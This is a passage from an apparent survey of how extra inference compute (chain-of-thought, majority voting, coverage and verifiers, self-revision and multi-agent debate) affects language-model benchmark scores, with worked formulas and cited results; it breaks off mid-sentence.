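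One MATH-500 question asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. With chain-of-thought, a Qwen3 model wrote 218 tokens and correctly answered 3/2. In the requested baseline, it did not follow the instruction and explained in 84 tokens that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, again answering 3/2. In the forced baseline, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. Chain-of-thought therefore improved the result on this question only relative to the forced baseline.

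Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit. A model's *w* is the share of its requested answers that are long. The average *w* was 43% on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but individual models ranged from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. An evaluator can compute *w* by counting tokens, without an answer key.

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A judge model checked a sample of 2,525 requested answers for reasoning. On these three benchmarks, it detected reasoning in at most 1% of short answers, and in 68% of long answers on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added words, for example by repeating the question, so *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

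Long requested answers were much more accurate than forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions where requested answers were long, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought. Where requested answers were short, they were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to the same questions.

The wording of the request also affects the reported gain. On GSM8K, the average *w* was 100% with no instruction about working and still 33% with an instruction forbidding it "under any circumstances". Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings that Ariel and colleagues tried. Two evaluators who both ask for "just the answer" can therefore report different gains for the same model if their prompts differ by one sentence.

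### The corrected gain

Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. Suppose that the model is as accurate in its long requested answers as it is with chain-of-thought, and as accurate in its short ones as it is when the evaluator forces the answer. Then

*R* ≈ *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*,

and the gain over the requested baseline is

*C* − *R* ≈ (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

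The right-hand side is the corrected gain, an estimate of the gain over the requested baseline, calculated from the gain over the forced one. For a model that writes long answers to 80% of questions, the corrected gain is about a fifth of the gain over the forced baseline. The formula is approximate because it treats every long answer as a reasoned one and ignores that models write long answers more often on harder questions.

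The formula worked well for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought gained 16.0 points over forced answers. Under the requested baseline, the model gave long answers 79% of the time, so the formula predicts that chain-of-thought would gain 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points over that baseline. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9.

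An evaluator who had only the 2.7 points might conclude that such a strong model hardly needs to write out its reasoning. In fact it was already doing so in most of its "direct" answers. The judge model read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers on the two mathematics benchmarks and found reasoning in every one. Smaller runs of 100 questions per benchmark gave these results:

| Qwen4-Max, reasoning mode off | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
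|---|---|---|---|
| Forced accuracy | 90.2% | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Requested accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| Chain-of-thought accuracy | 96.3% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| *w* | 76% | 76% | 39% |
| Gain over forced baseline | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 |
| Corrected gain | 1.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Gain over requested baseline | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 |

### When models swap places

If every model reasoned equally often in its requested answers, all the gains would shrink by a similar proportion and comparisons between models would survive. But *w* varies widely, so some gains shrink much more than others. Ariel and colleagues repeated the experiment on six larger models, and two of them show the effect on GSM8K:

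| | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | Gain over forced | Gain over requested | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 56.2% | 56.5% | 96.8% | 40.6 | 40.4 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.5% | 56.4% | 95.1% | 60.6 | 38.8 | 41% |

Both models reached about 56% on the requested baseline, Mistral with bare answers and Llama by writing at length in two out of five replies. Measured against that baseline, the two models look almost identical, with a slightly larger gain for Mistral. When the evaluators prevented Llama from writing at length, its accuracy fell to 34.5% and its gain became 20 points larger than Mistral's.

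In the main panel, 20% of model pairs changed order in this way on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but on MATH-500, 314 of the 406 pairs had gains at least 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still swapped. Switching prompt templates reordered only 4% to 8% of pairs. The shares are uncertain because the panel has only 29 models. On GSM8K, the 95% interval is roughly 12% to 33%.

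The corrected gain reduced the number of pairs in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the marking program accepted right answers in the wrong format.

Ariel and colleagues had set aside a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, to test their findings after finishing the other analyses. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The baselines again disagreed on 21% of pairs, but the correction failed. Chain-of-thought added less than a point for the typical model, so small chance differences were enough to reorder the models. Many of the correct answers are also long names, which makes length a poor sign of reasoning. Only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained reasoning, and a cut-off of 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that did. The correction is useful when answers are short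 and reasoning helps a lot, as in mathematics, and an evaluator should check both conditions before applying it elsewhere.

The choice of baseline can also change general conclusions. Kojima and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought helps larger models more. On MATH-500, this held in seven of eight model series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one. The Wharton finding that older and smaller models benefit most also uses the requested baseline. It may well be right about how much a step-by-step prompt helps a user, but it cannot show that stronger models depend less on written reasoning. In Ariel and colleagues' panel, models with more accurate forced answers tended to improve more over those answers when they used chain-of-thought.

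Five-shot prompting gave the most surprising reversal. On GSM8K, five exemplars with answers alone lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points in the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points in the forced baseline. The exemplars cut the average *w* from 43.7% to 4.0% because models imitated the exemplars' bare answers. This lowered accuracy in the requested baseline, where working had been producing many of the correct answers, but not in the forced baseline, where there was no working to lose. MMLU's standard exemplars also give only a letter, so some of what Philip and Stapleton gained by writing out the reasoning may have come from removing this effect.

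### Which baseline to use

A team deciding whether to add a step-by-step instruction to its product needs the requested baseline, with the exact wording it uses now. If the model already reasons under that wording, the instruction will add little, and a large gain over forced answers is irrelevant to the decision. The forced baseline is needed by researchers who want to know how much a model's accuracy depends on written working, and by teams whose products allow only a few tokens per reply to limit delay or cost.

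Ariel and colleagues estimated how much a team would lose by using the wrong baseline to choose models, if its budget covered chain-of-thought for only one model in three and it wanted the models that gain most. If the team asks its models for final answers but chooses by forced-baseline gains, it loses 8.8 more points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 more on MATH-500 than if it chose by requested-baseline gains. A team that makes the opposite mistake loses 2 to 3 points. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can use each baseline for half of its trial questions, which limited the worst-case loss on all four benchmarks.

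The forced baseline also has problems, because writing the start of a model's reply can change more than the amount of reasoning. One Qwen model rarely wrote working in either case, but scored 36% on MATH-500 with requested answers and 51% with forced ones. Lei and colleagues found that some models put their reasoning in the answer box or left the box empty. Formatting can also distort the result. A small Mistral model's forced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 18% when the marking program required the exact format and 49% when it accepted any clear answer. The more lenient marking alone reduced the model's measured gain from 60 points to 34.

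These choices are harder to avoid with the newest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An evaluator can still ask for only the answer, or write the start of the reply where the developer's software allows it. But a model asked for only the answer can still generate thousands of hidden reasoning tokens before returning a single number, which would give it a *w* of zero and a very strong "direct" score. For Qwen4-Max, Ariel and colleagues confirmed that the provider had billed no reasoning tokens. When a provider does bill for them, comparing a step-by-step prompt with a plain request measures only what the extra wording adds to reasoning the model already does. Where a developer offers several levels of reasoning effort, an evaluator can compare those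 levels but still has no baseline without reasoning.

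## Sampling many answers: majority votes, coverage and verifiers

Chain-of-thought uses extra tokens on a single answer. An evaluator can also use extra tokens to run the model several times on the same question and combine the answers, for example by vote. Philip and Stapleton did this with their nine replies per question, and some developers' launch charts include scores from such votes.

One set of samples can yield three different scores. Suppose a model answers the question about daps and baps ten times, and writes 40 (the right answer) four times and 28, 21 and 30 twice each. Its average single-answer accuracy is 40%. A majority vote scores 100%, because 40 is the most common answer. Coverage, which counts a question as solved if any sample is right, is also 100%. If all six wrong answers had been 28, the average and the coverage would be the same, but the majority vote would score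 0%.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over written reasoning and called it self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample *m* replies at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning differs between replies.
3. Ignore the reasoning, extract the final answers *a*₁, …, *aₘ* and submit the most common one.

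In symbols, the submitted answer is

*â* = argmaxₐ Σᵢ **1**(*aᵢ* = *a*),

where **1**(*aᵢ* = *a*) is 1 if reply *i* gives the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. Despite the name "majority vote", the winner needs only more votes than any other answer.

The method relies on correct answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do. In one example problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled replies gave the correct answer, 25. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other first placed the second stop at mile 45.

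With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples usually gave most of the gain. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the reply, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The weights made little difference because they were nearly equal for all replies to a question.

As with chain-of-thought, the gain from voting depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues compared votes with greedy decoding, which often beats a single random sample. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the smaller model UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, about 19.7% with one sample and 25.3% with a majority vote over ten samples. The vote gained about 5.6 points over one sample but only 1.7 over greedy decoding.

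Self-consistency also needs answers that software can compare. It suits numbers and option letters, but is harder to apply to code because two correct programs rarely match character for character.

### When votes help and when they hurt

The mathematics is simplest for a question with one right answer and one possible wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p* on each independent try, a vote of *n* tries (with *n* odd) is right with probability

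*V*(*n*, *p*) = Σⱼ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* tries out of *n*. Nine votes raise a question from 60% to 73%, and lower one from 40% to 27%. With enough votes, the model always gets the 60% question right and always gets the 40% question wrong.

A benchmark usually contains both kinds of question. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on 70% of the questions and a 30% chance on the rest:

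| Samples per question | Average single answer | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 65.0% | 71.6% | 98.8% |
| 25 | 65.0% | 70.5% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 65.0% | 70.0% | over 99.9% |

Adding votes raises the score at first because accuracy on the easier questions climbs quickly. By nine votes, that accuracy has reached 98% and can rise little further, while accuracy on the harder questions has dropped from 30% to 10% and is still falling. Further votes lower the score towards 70%, the share of easier questions.

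Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out the theory behind this rise and fall. If a share *α* of the questions has accuracy *p*₁ above one half and the rest have accuracy *p*₂ below it, and the score peaks at all, the best number of votes is approximately

*K*\* = 2 log[*α*(2*p*₁ − 1) / ((1 − *α*)(1 − 2*p*₂))] / log[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))].

For the benchmark above this gives 9.2, so nine votes. (The theorem in the same paper about which mixtures rise and then fall has its condition on *α* the wrong way round. It would have this benchmark improving for ever.)

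Chen and colleagues also observed the pattern in GPT-3.5. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. For one claim, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls was almost certain to be wrong.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. It only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are spread evenly, taking nine votes raises its accuracy to about 60%, with ties broken at random. If its wrong answers are all the same, taking nine votes lowers it to 27%. Voting can therefore affect the accuracy of two models very differently, even when their single-answer accuracy is identical.

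Evaluators who may later want a voting score should save the answers themselves, not just whether each one was right. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) point out in *Which Answers Agree?* that right or wrong marks are generally not enough to calculate how a vote would have scored, because they don't show which wrong answers agreed.

Majority voting can lower a weak model's chance of answering a hard question correctly. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared majority votes over 64 answers with single answers on GPQA-Diamond, and found that voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. The total score did not necessarily fall, because a question that drops from 5% to zero lowers it far less than a question that rises from 60% to 100% raises it. But a user with a single hard question could easily be worse off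 by voting. Bahuguna also found that neither agreement among a few early samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens could identify those questions in advance.

### Coverage and lucky guesses

If a model has probability *p* of answering a question correctly on each try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is right is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

At *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 100, the probability of at least one right answer is 99.4%. About five of the 100 answers would be right, but the user would have no way of knowing which. Benchmark coverage, also called pass@*k*, is this probability of at least one right answer, averaged over all the questions.

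Evaluators don't know *p* and have to estimate coverage from a limited number of samples. If *c* of *N* samples are right, the usual estimate for *k* tries is

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

which is the chance that a random selection of *k* samples includes a right one. With two right answers in ten samples, the estimate for five tries is 78%. Putting *c*/*N* = 0.2 into the simpler formula gives 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) applies the same idea to voting, by averaging the result of the vote over all selections of *k* samples. The difference between the two estimates is the share of questions where the model produced a right answer and the vote missed it.

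Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took up to 10,000 samples per question to find out how far coverage would rise:

| Model and benchmark | Fewer samples | More samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 128 MATH problems | 82.9% (100 samples) | 98.4% (10,000) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% (1) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |

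For most models and tasks, the curve *c* ≈ exp(*akᵇ*), with *a* and *b* fitted to the data, described coverage *c* well. Gains slow as the number of samples *k* grows, because the questions still unsolved have a smaller and smaller *p*, the chance that a single sample is right. A 50% chance of at least one right answer takes about 0.69/*p* samples, which is 14 at *p* = 5% but nearly 700 at *p* = 0.1%. Training can make this worse. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that later stages of training often narrow a model to a few strategies, which can leave almost no chance of sampling the one that works.

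Coverage also counts lucky guesses. On a four-option exam such as GPQA-Diamond, random guessing reaches 76% coverage in five tries and 94% in ten. This weakens a finding in Balachandran, Chen and colleagues' *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a Microsoft study of nine models on eight tasks. GPT-4o's coverage over five tries on GPQA-Diamond came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average score. The study treats a small gap like this as a sign that better selection could bring an ordinary model close to a reasoning model.

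Numerical answers are harder to guess, though many MATH answers are small whole numbers. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that got 0.27% of MATH problems right on one try, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 tries. Some of that coverage probably comes from lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct replies by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K questions and found sound reasoning in over 90%, but they report no such check for Pythia. Coverage is most informative for tasks such as programming and formal proof, where a guess almost never works.

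### Choosing among the candidates

To submit one answer, a system needs a verifier, which is anything that picks among the candidates. In best-of-*n* selection, the verifier gives each candidate *yᵢ* for question *x* a score *s*(*x*, *yᵢ*), and the system submits

*ŷ* = argmaxᵢ *s*(*x*, *yᵢ*).

Papers use "best-of-*n*" in two senses. Brown and colleagues use it for selection by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), while Balachandran and colleagues use it for selection by a perfect verifier, which makes their best-of-5 the same as coverage over five tries. A reader who mistakes the second kind of score for the first can overestimate a system by tens of points.

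A system can submit a right answer only if it has one, so

accuracy = coverage × selection rate,

where the selection rate is the share of covered questions on which the verifier picks a right answer. On the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model and a vote weighted by the reward model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the most improved of these methods went from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage went from 82.9% to 98.4%. Its selection rate therefore fell from 49% to 42%. The newly covered questions were ones where a right answer turned up a few times in thousands, and a rare answer cannot win a vote. The reward model did not find those answers either.

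Newer language models have had similar trouble as judges. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested several ways of choosing among complete attempts at agent tasks, and all of them fell short of coverage. GPT-5 as an outside judge generally did worse than the models judging their own attempts. It sometimes rejected a correct attempt even when it had only one attempt to judge.

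Any method that overrides the majority vote can also get questions wrong that the vote had right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts rescues, where the change corrects a wrong answer, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A method with 12 rescues and 10 regressions has the same net gain as one with 2 rescues and no regressions, but it is much riskier to use.

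Proof checkers and test suites can do better because they check the work itself. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. If the formal statement matches the intended problem, an accepted proof is correct, however many failed attempts came before it. The selection rate is then 100% and accuracy equals coverage. A checker that occasionally rejects correct work does less harm than one that accepts incorrect work, because the system can keep sampling.

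This is why Brown and colleagues could report their 56% on SWE-bench Lite as problems solved, and compare it with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But the comparison favours their method, because they selected among 250 attempts using the same tests that the benchmark uses for marking, and the 43% system had no such help. A programmer with a new bug report seldom has a complete set of tests for the fix, and would have to write them or choose an attempt some other way.

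Some of the tests were also unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on another, and a system with 250 attempts has many chances of a lucky pass. Brown and colleagues found similar results when they removed those problems. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

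### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Test suites can also accept wrong programs. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

Errors like this put a ceiling on resampling. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is right, and *f* the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests. If the tests accept every right solution and the system samples until something passes, the submitted answer is right with probability

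*p* / (*p* + *f*).

With *p* = 5% and *f* = 2%, that is 71%. Coverage at 100 samples is 99.4%, but drawing more samples will not raise the accuracy above 71%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how low this ceiling is. They sampled solutions to HumanEval tasks and selected those that passed the original tests. They then graded the selected solutions with HumanEval+, which has many more tests for the same tasks and so can catch errors that the original tests miss. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions turned out to be wrong. For many of these models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so they could not have matched it even with unlimited samples.

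Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct solution as 1, subtracted a penalty for each false pass, and looked for the number of attempts with the highest average reward. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even without a penalty for compute. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a pass is more likely to be false. In the example above, sampling until something passes gives an average reward of (*p* − 4*f*)/(*p* + *f*), or −0.43 per question, which is worse than the 0 earned by not answering.

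These results come from short functions, and much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On nearly half of the HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong. Better tests raise the ceiling, but Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, and many real systems would have to rely on model-written tests, which may be worse.

### Votes with reasoning models

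In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found large gains from votes among 512 replies on problems from the AIME and HMMT mathematics competitions, even though a reasoning model can already try several approaches within one reply. They also tried keeping only the 10% of replies in which the model was most confident about its last 2,048 tokens, then taking a confidence-weighted vote among those.

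| Model | Benchmark | One answer | Vote of 512 | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 68.9% | 72.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
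| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The two competitions have only 30 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The paper's headline result, 99.9% on AIME 2025, is less than one question above the plain vote. It also comes from the best of several filters, and the same filter lowered GPT-OSS-120B's HMMT score by four points. The gains for DeepSeek-8B are larger, at 14 points on HMMT.

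In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, whereas most studies compare reasoning models with other models that also differ in size and training. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, the wrong answers agreed with each other more often, which is bad for voting because it depends on wrong answers being scattered. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8B model to the same question matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off.

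But reasoning also reduced the number of questions a majority vote could get wrong. On average, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14%. Across eight models on MATH-500, a majority vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both the reasoning and the non-reasoning models. The reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because they already scored around 95%.

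Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by signals such as confidence or reply length. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain vote by a statistically significant margin. This need not contradict Fu and colleagues' results, because Althoubi tested weighting and not filtering. Fu and colleagues also found that weighting by average confidence without a filter hardly changed the score. The evidence for filtering is promising for some models and negative for others, so a team would have to test it on its own tasks.

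Results with smaller votes are mixed too. On *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of samples doubled, up to 16. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) found that the gains from voting levelled off quickly on AIME 2025 and GPQA. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a majority vote over three answers lowered accuracy on GPQA by 2.5 points at about three times the cost, though a drop that small on a few hundred questions could be chance.

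### What the extra samples cost

A vote of *n* generates about *n* times as many tokens as a single answer. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a vote of 512 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82% and used 100 million extra tokens. Fourteen points on a 30-question exam is about four questions, so each additional correct answer took roughly 24 million tokens. The samples can run in parallel, so the user may not have to wait much longer, but the extra tokens still cost money.

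Some of the computation is easy to avoid. In a planned vote of nine, the system can stop as soon as one answer has five votes, since the others can no longer catch up. If the model answers a two-choice question correctly 80% of the time, this takes 6.2 samples on average. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) surveys more ambitious methods, which stop sampling once the leading answer looks stable, predict how many samples a question needs, or share one budget across many questions. Fu and colleagues cut the number of tokens by up to 84.7% by stopping low-confidence replies partway through.

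A verifier also uses computing that could go toward sampling more answers. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared plain voting with a verifier model that checked each solution 32 times, using Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. With a small computing budget, voting over more answers worked better. The verifier system needed eight times as much computing to match the vote, and 128 times as much to do 3.8% better than the best vote.

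Models given the same number of samples can use very different numbers of tokens. Balachandran and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within about three points of each other on AIME 2025, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Because prices also differ, taking more samples from a cheaper model can cost less overall. In 2024, Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2 five times on each SWE-bench Lite problem and solved 29.6% of the problems at least once, for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7%. The DeepSeek figure assumes that the benchmark's own tests are used to choose among the five attempts.

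The alternative to sampling more answers is to train a better model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares the two by estimating a technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would raise a score by the same amount. The techniques it surveys include selecting among several answers, and most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. But a developer pays for training only once, while a majority vote over 40 answers makes every question about 40 times as expensive. That is affordable for a 500-question benchmark but may not be for a product that answers millions of questions a day.

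## Self-critique, debate and multi-agent pipelines at equal cost

A majority vote combines samples that the model generated independently. SmartGPT's researcher and resolver, by contrast, each received earlier replies as input. Many later pipelines work the same way, under names such as reflection, debate and multi-agent collaboration. They use several times as much compute as a single answer, so when one of them scores higher, the extra samples alone may explain the gain.

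### Three designs and their calls

In self-revision, the model answers the question, reviews its answer for problems, then answers again with the review in the prompt. One round takes three calls in total and two rounds take five. The later prompts contain only the question and the model's own text, so they add no outside information.

A debate starts with several copies of a model answering independently. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest answers and keeps or changes its own. After the last round, a vote decides the final answer. Three copies and three rounds make nine calls. The answers that each copy reads come from the same model responding to the same question.

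Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested several pipelines that divide the work among roles. In their sequential version, a planner splits the question into steps, a worker handles each step and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer, so a four-step question takes six calls. In another version, four roles (two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic) each read the whole question before an aggregator combines their replies, which takes five calls. A pipeline adds new information only if a worker has a tool or document that the single model would lack.

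Tran and Kiela connect this to a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single model could read, and *M* the messages that agents compute from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of *C* would do at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*. Real models are not perfect readers, and they often get more out of a question by calculating for longer. Messages between agents are one way to spend that calculation and votes are another, and the theorem doesn't settle which works better.

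### Revision without outside feedback

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-revision. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced some of them to the stopping rule. The evaluators had checked each answer against the answer key and asked for a revision only when it was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds with that check, then two rounds without it:

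| | One answer | Revision with the answer key | Revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key is used to choose which answers to revise, right answers are kept and wrong ones get another try, so the score cannot fall even if the model is bad at revising. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing at random among the untried ones would correct half of the wrong answers within two rounds. Random guessing would reach 87.9% starting from GPT-3.5's answers and 91.0% starting from GPT-4's, while GPT-4's own revisions reached only 85.5%.

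GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA is probably partly due to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. With three more neutrally worded prompts, GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84.0% to between 81.0% and 83.5% after two rounds. The smallest of these drops amounts to one question in a sample of 200. The results are good evidence that these models gained nothing from revising their answers on their own, but weaker evidence that revision always lowers accuracy.

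Whether revision helps depends on two rates. Suppose a round repairs a share *a* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. If the starting accuracy is *p*, the change is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *ps*,

which is positive only when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *s*). Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives this threshold for rounds of debate, and the same arithmetic applies to self-revision. If a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, the threshold is 80%. Revision then adds 2.5 points to a score of 70% and takes 2.5 points off a score of 90%. The answer key in the earlier experiments forced *s* to zero, which puts the threshold at 100%.

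GPT-4 corrected few answers, partly because it rarely detected its errors. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked it to judge its own answers with a yes or no. On GSM8K, it accepted 99.2% of its right answers but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones. On MATH, it rejected 46.1% of its wrong answers but also 9% of its right ones.

Some other early gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback stage made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, one call covered 81.8% of the words, compared with 61.1% for seven calls of the original procedure. Revising those answers lowered coverage to 75.1%.

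Reasoning models now review their work within a single reply, so the 2023 scores are out of date. More recent evidence still suggests that the final answer depends mostly on the first attempt. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a reasoning model's text with the final one, and found that most later reflection confirmed the first answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step usually leads to a wrong final answer. Stronger models may even correct a smaller share of their errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li that found this and explained it by arguing that the errors stronger models still make are deeper.

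Another round can still help a reasoning model. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), revision raised Phi-4-reasoning from 74.0% to 78.3% on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference, although the study does not establish that the gain is statistically significant. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found substantial gains over a single pass from self-correction, debate and a noise control. On hard MMLU questions, self-correction in isolation matched or beat debate for all three models. The extra rounds seem to have mattered more than the messages exchanged between copies of a model.

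### A 5.7-point gain with equal calls

The most informative baseline for any of these pipelines is a majority vote with the same budget. A study of 23 open-weight models, most of them small, shows how much this can change. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran debates with three copies and three rounds, and compared them with votes over nine independent samples from the same model. Each benchmark had 100 questions, and the scores are averages over the models:

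| | One answer | Debate, nine calls | Vote, nine calls | Debate minus one answer | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | +6.6 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | +5.7 | −2.3 |

On CommonsenseQA, debate with nine calls gains 5.7 points over a single answer, while a vote over nine answers without discussion gains 8.0. Using six of the nine calls for discussion therefore loses 2.3 points. On GSM8K and MMLU, the differences between debate and the vote are too small to distinguish from zero.

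In the debates, copies of the model changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse, mostly in the first exchange. But voting with the same number of calls was at least as accurate.

Equal calls still favour the debate, because each copy has to reread the others' answers. Suppose *K* copies run for *T* rounds, and let *r* be the reply's share of the tokens in one ordinary sample (prompt plus reply). If each copy reads only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that a debate uses as many tokens as

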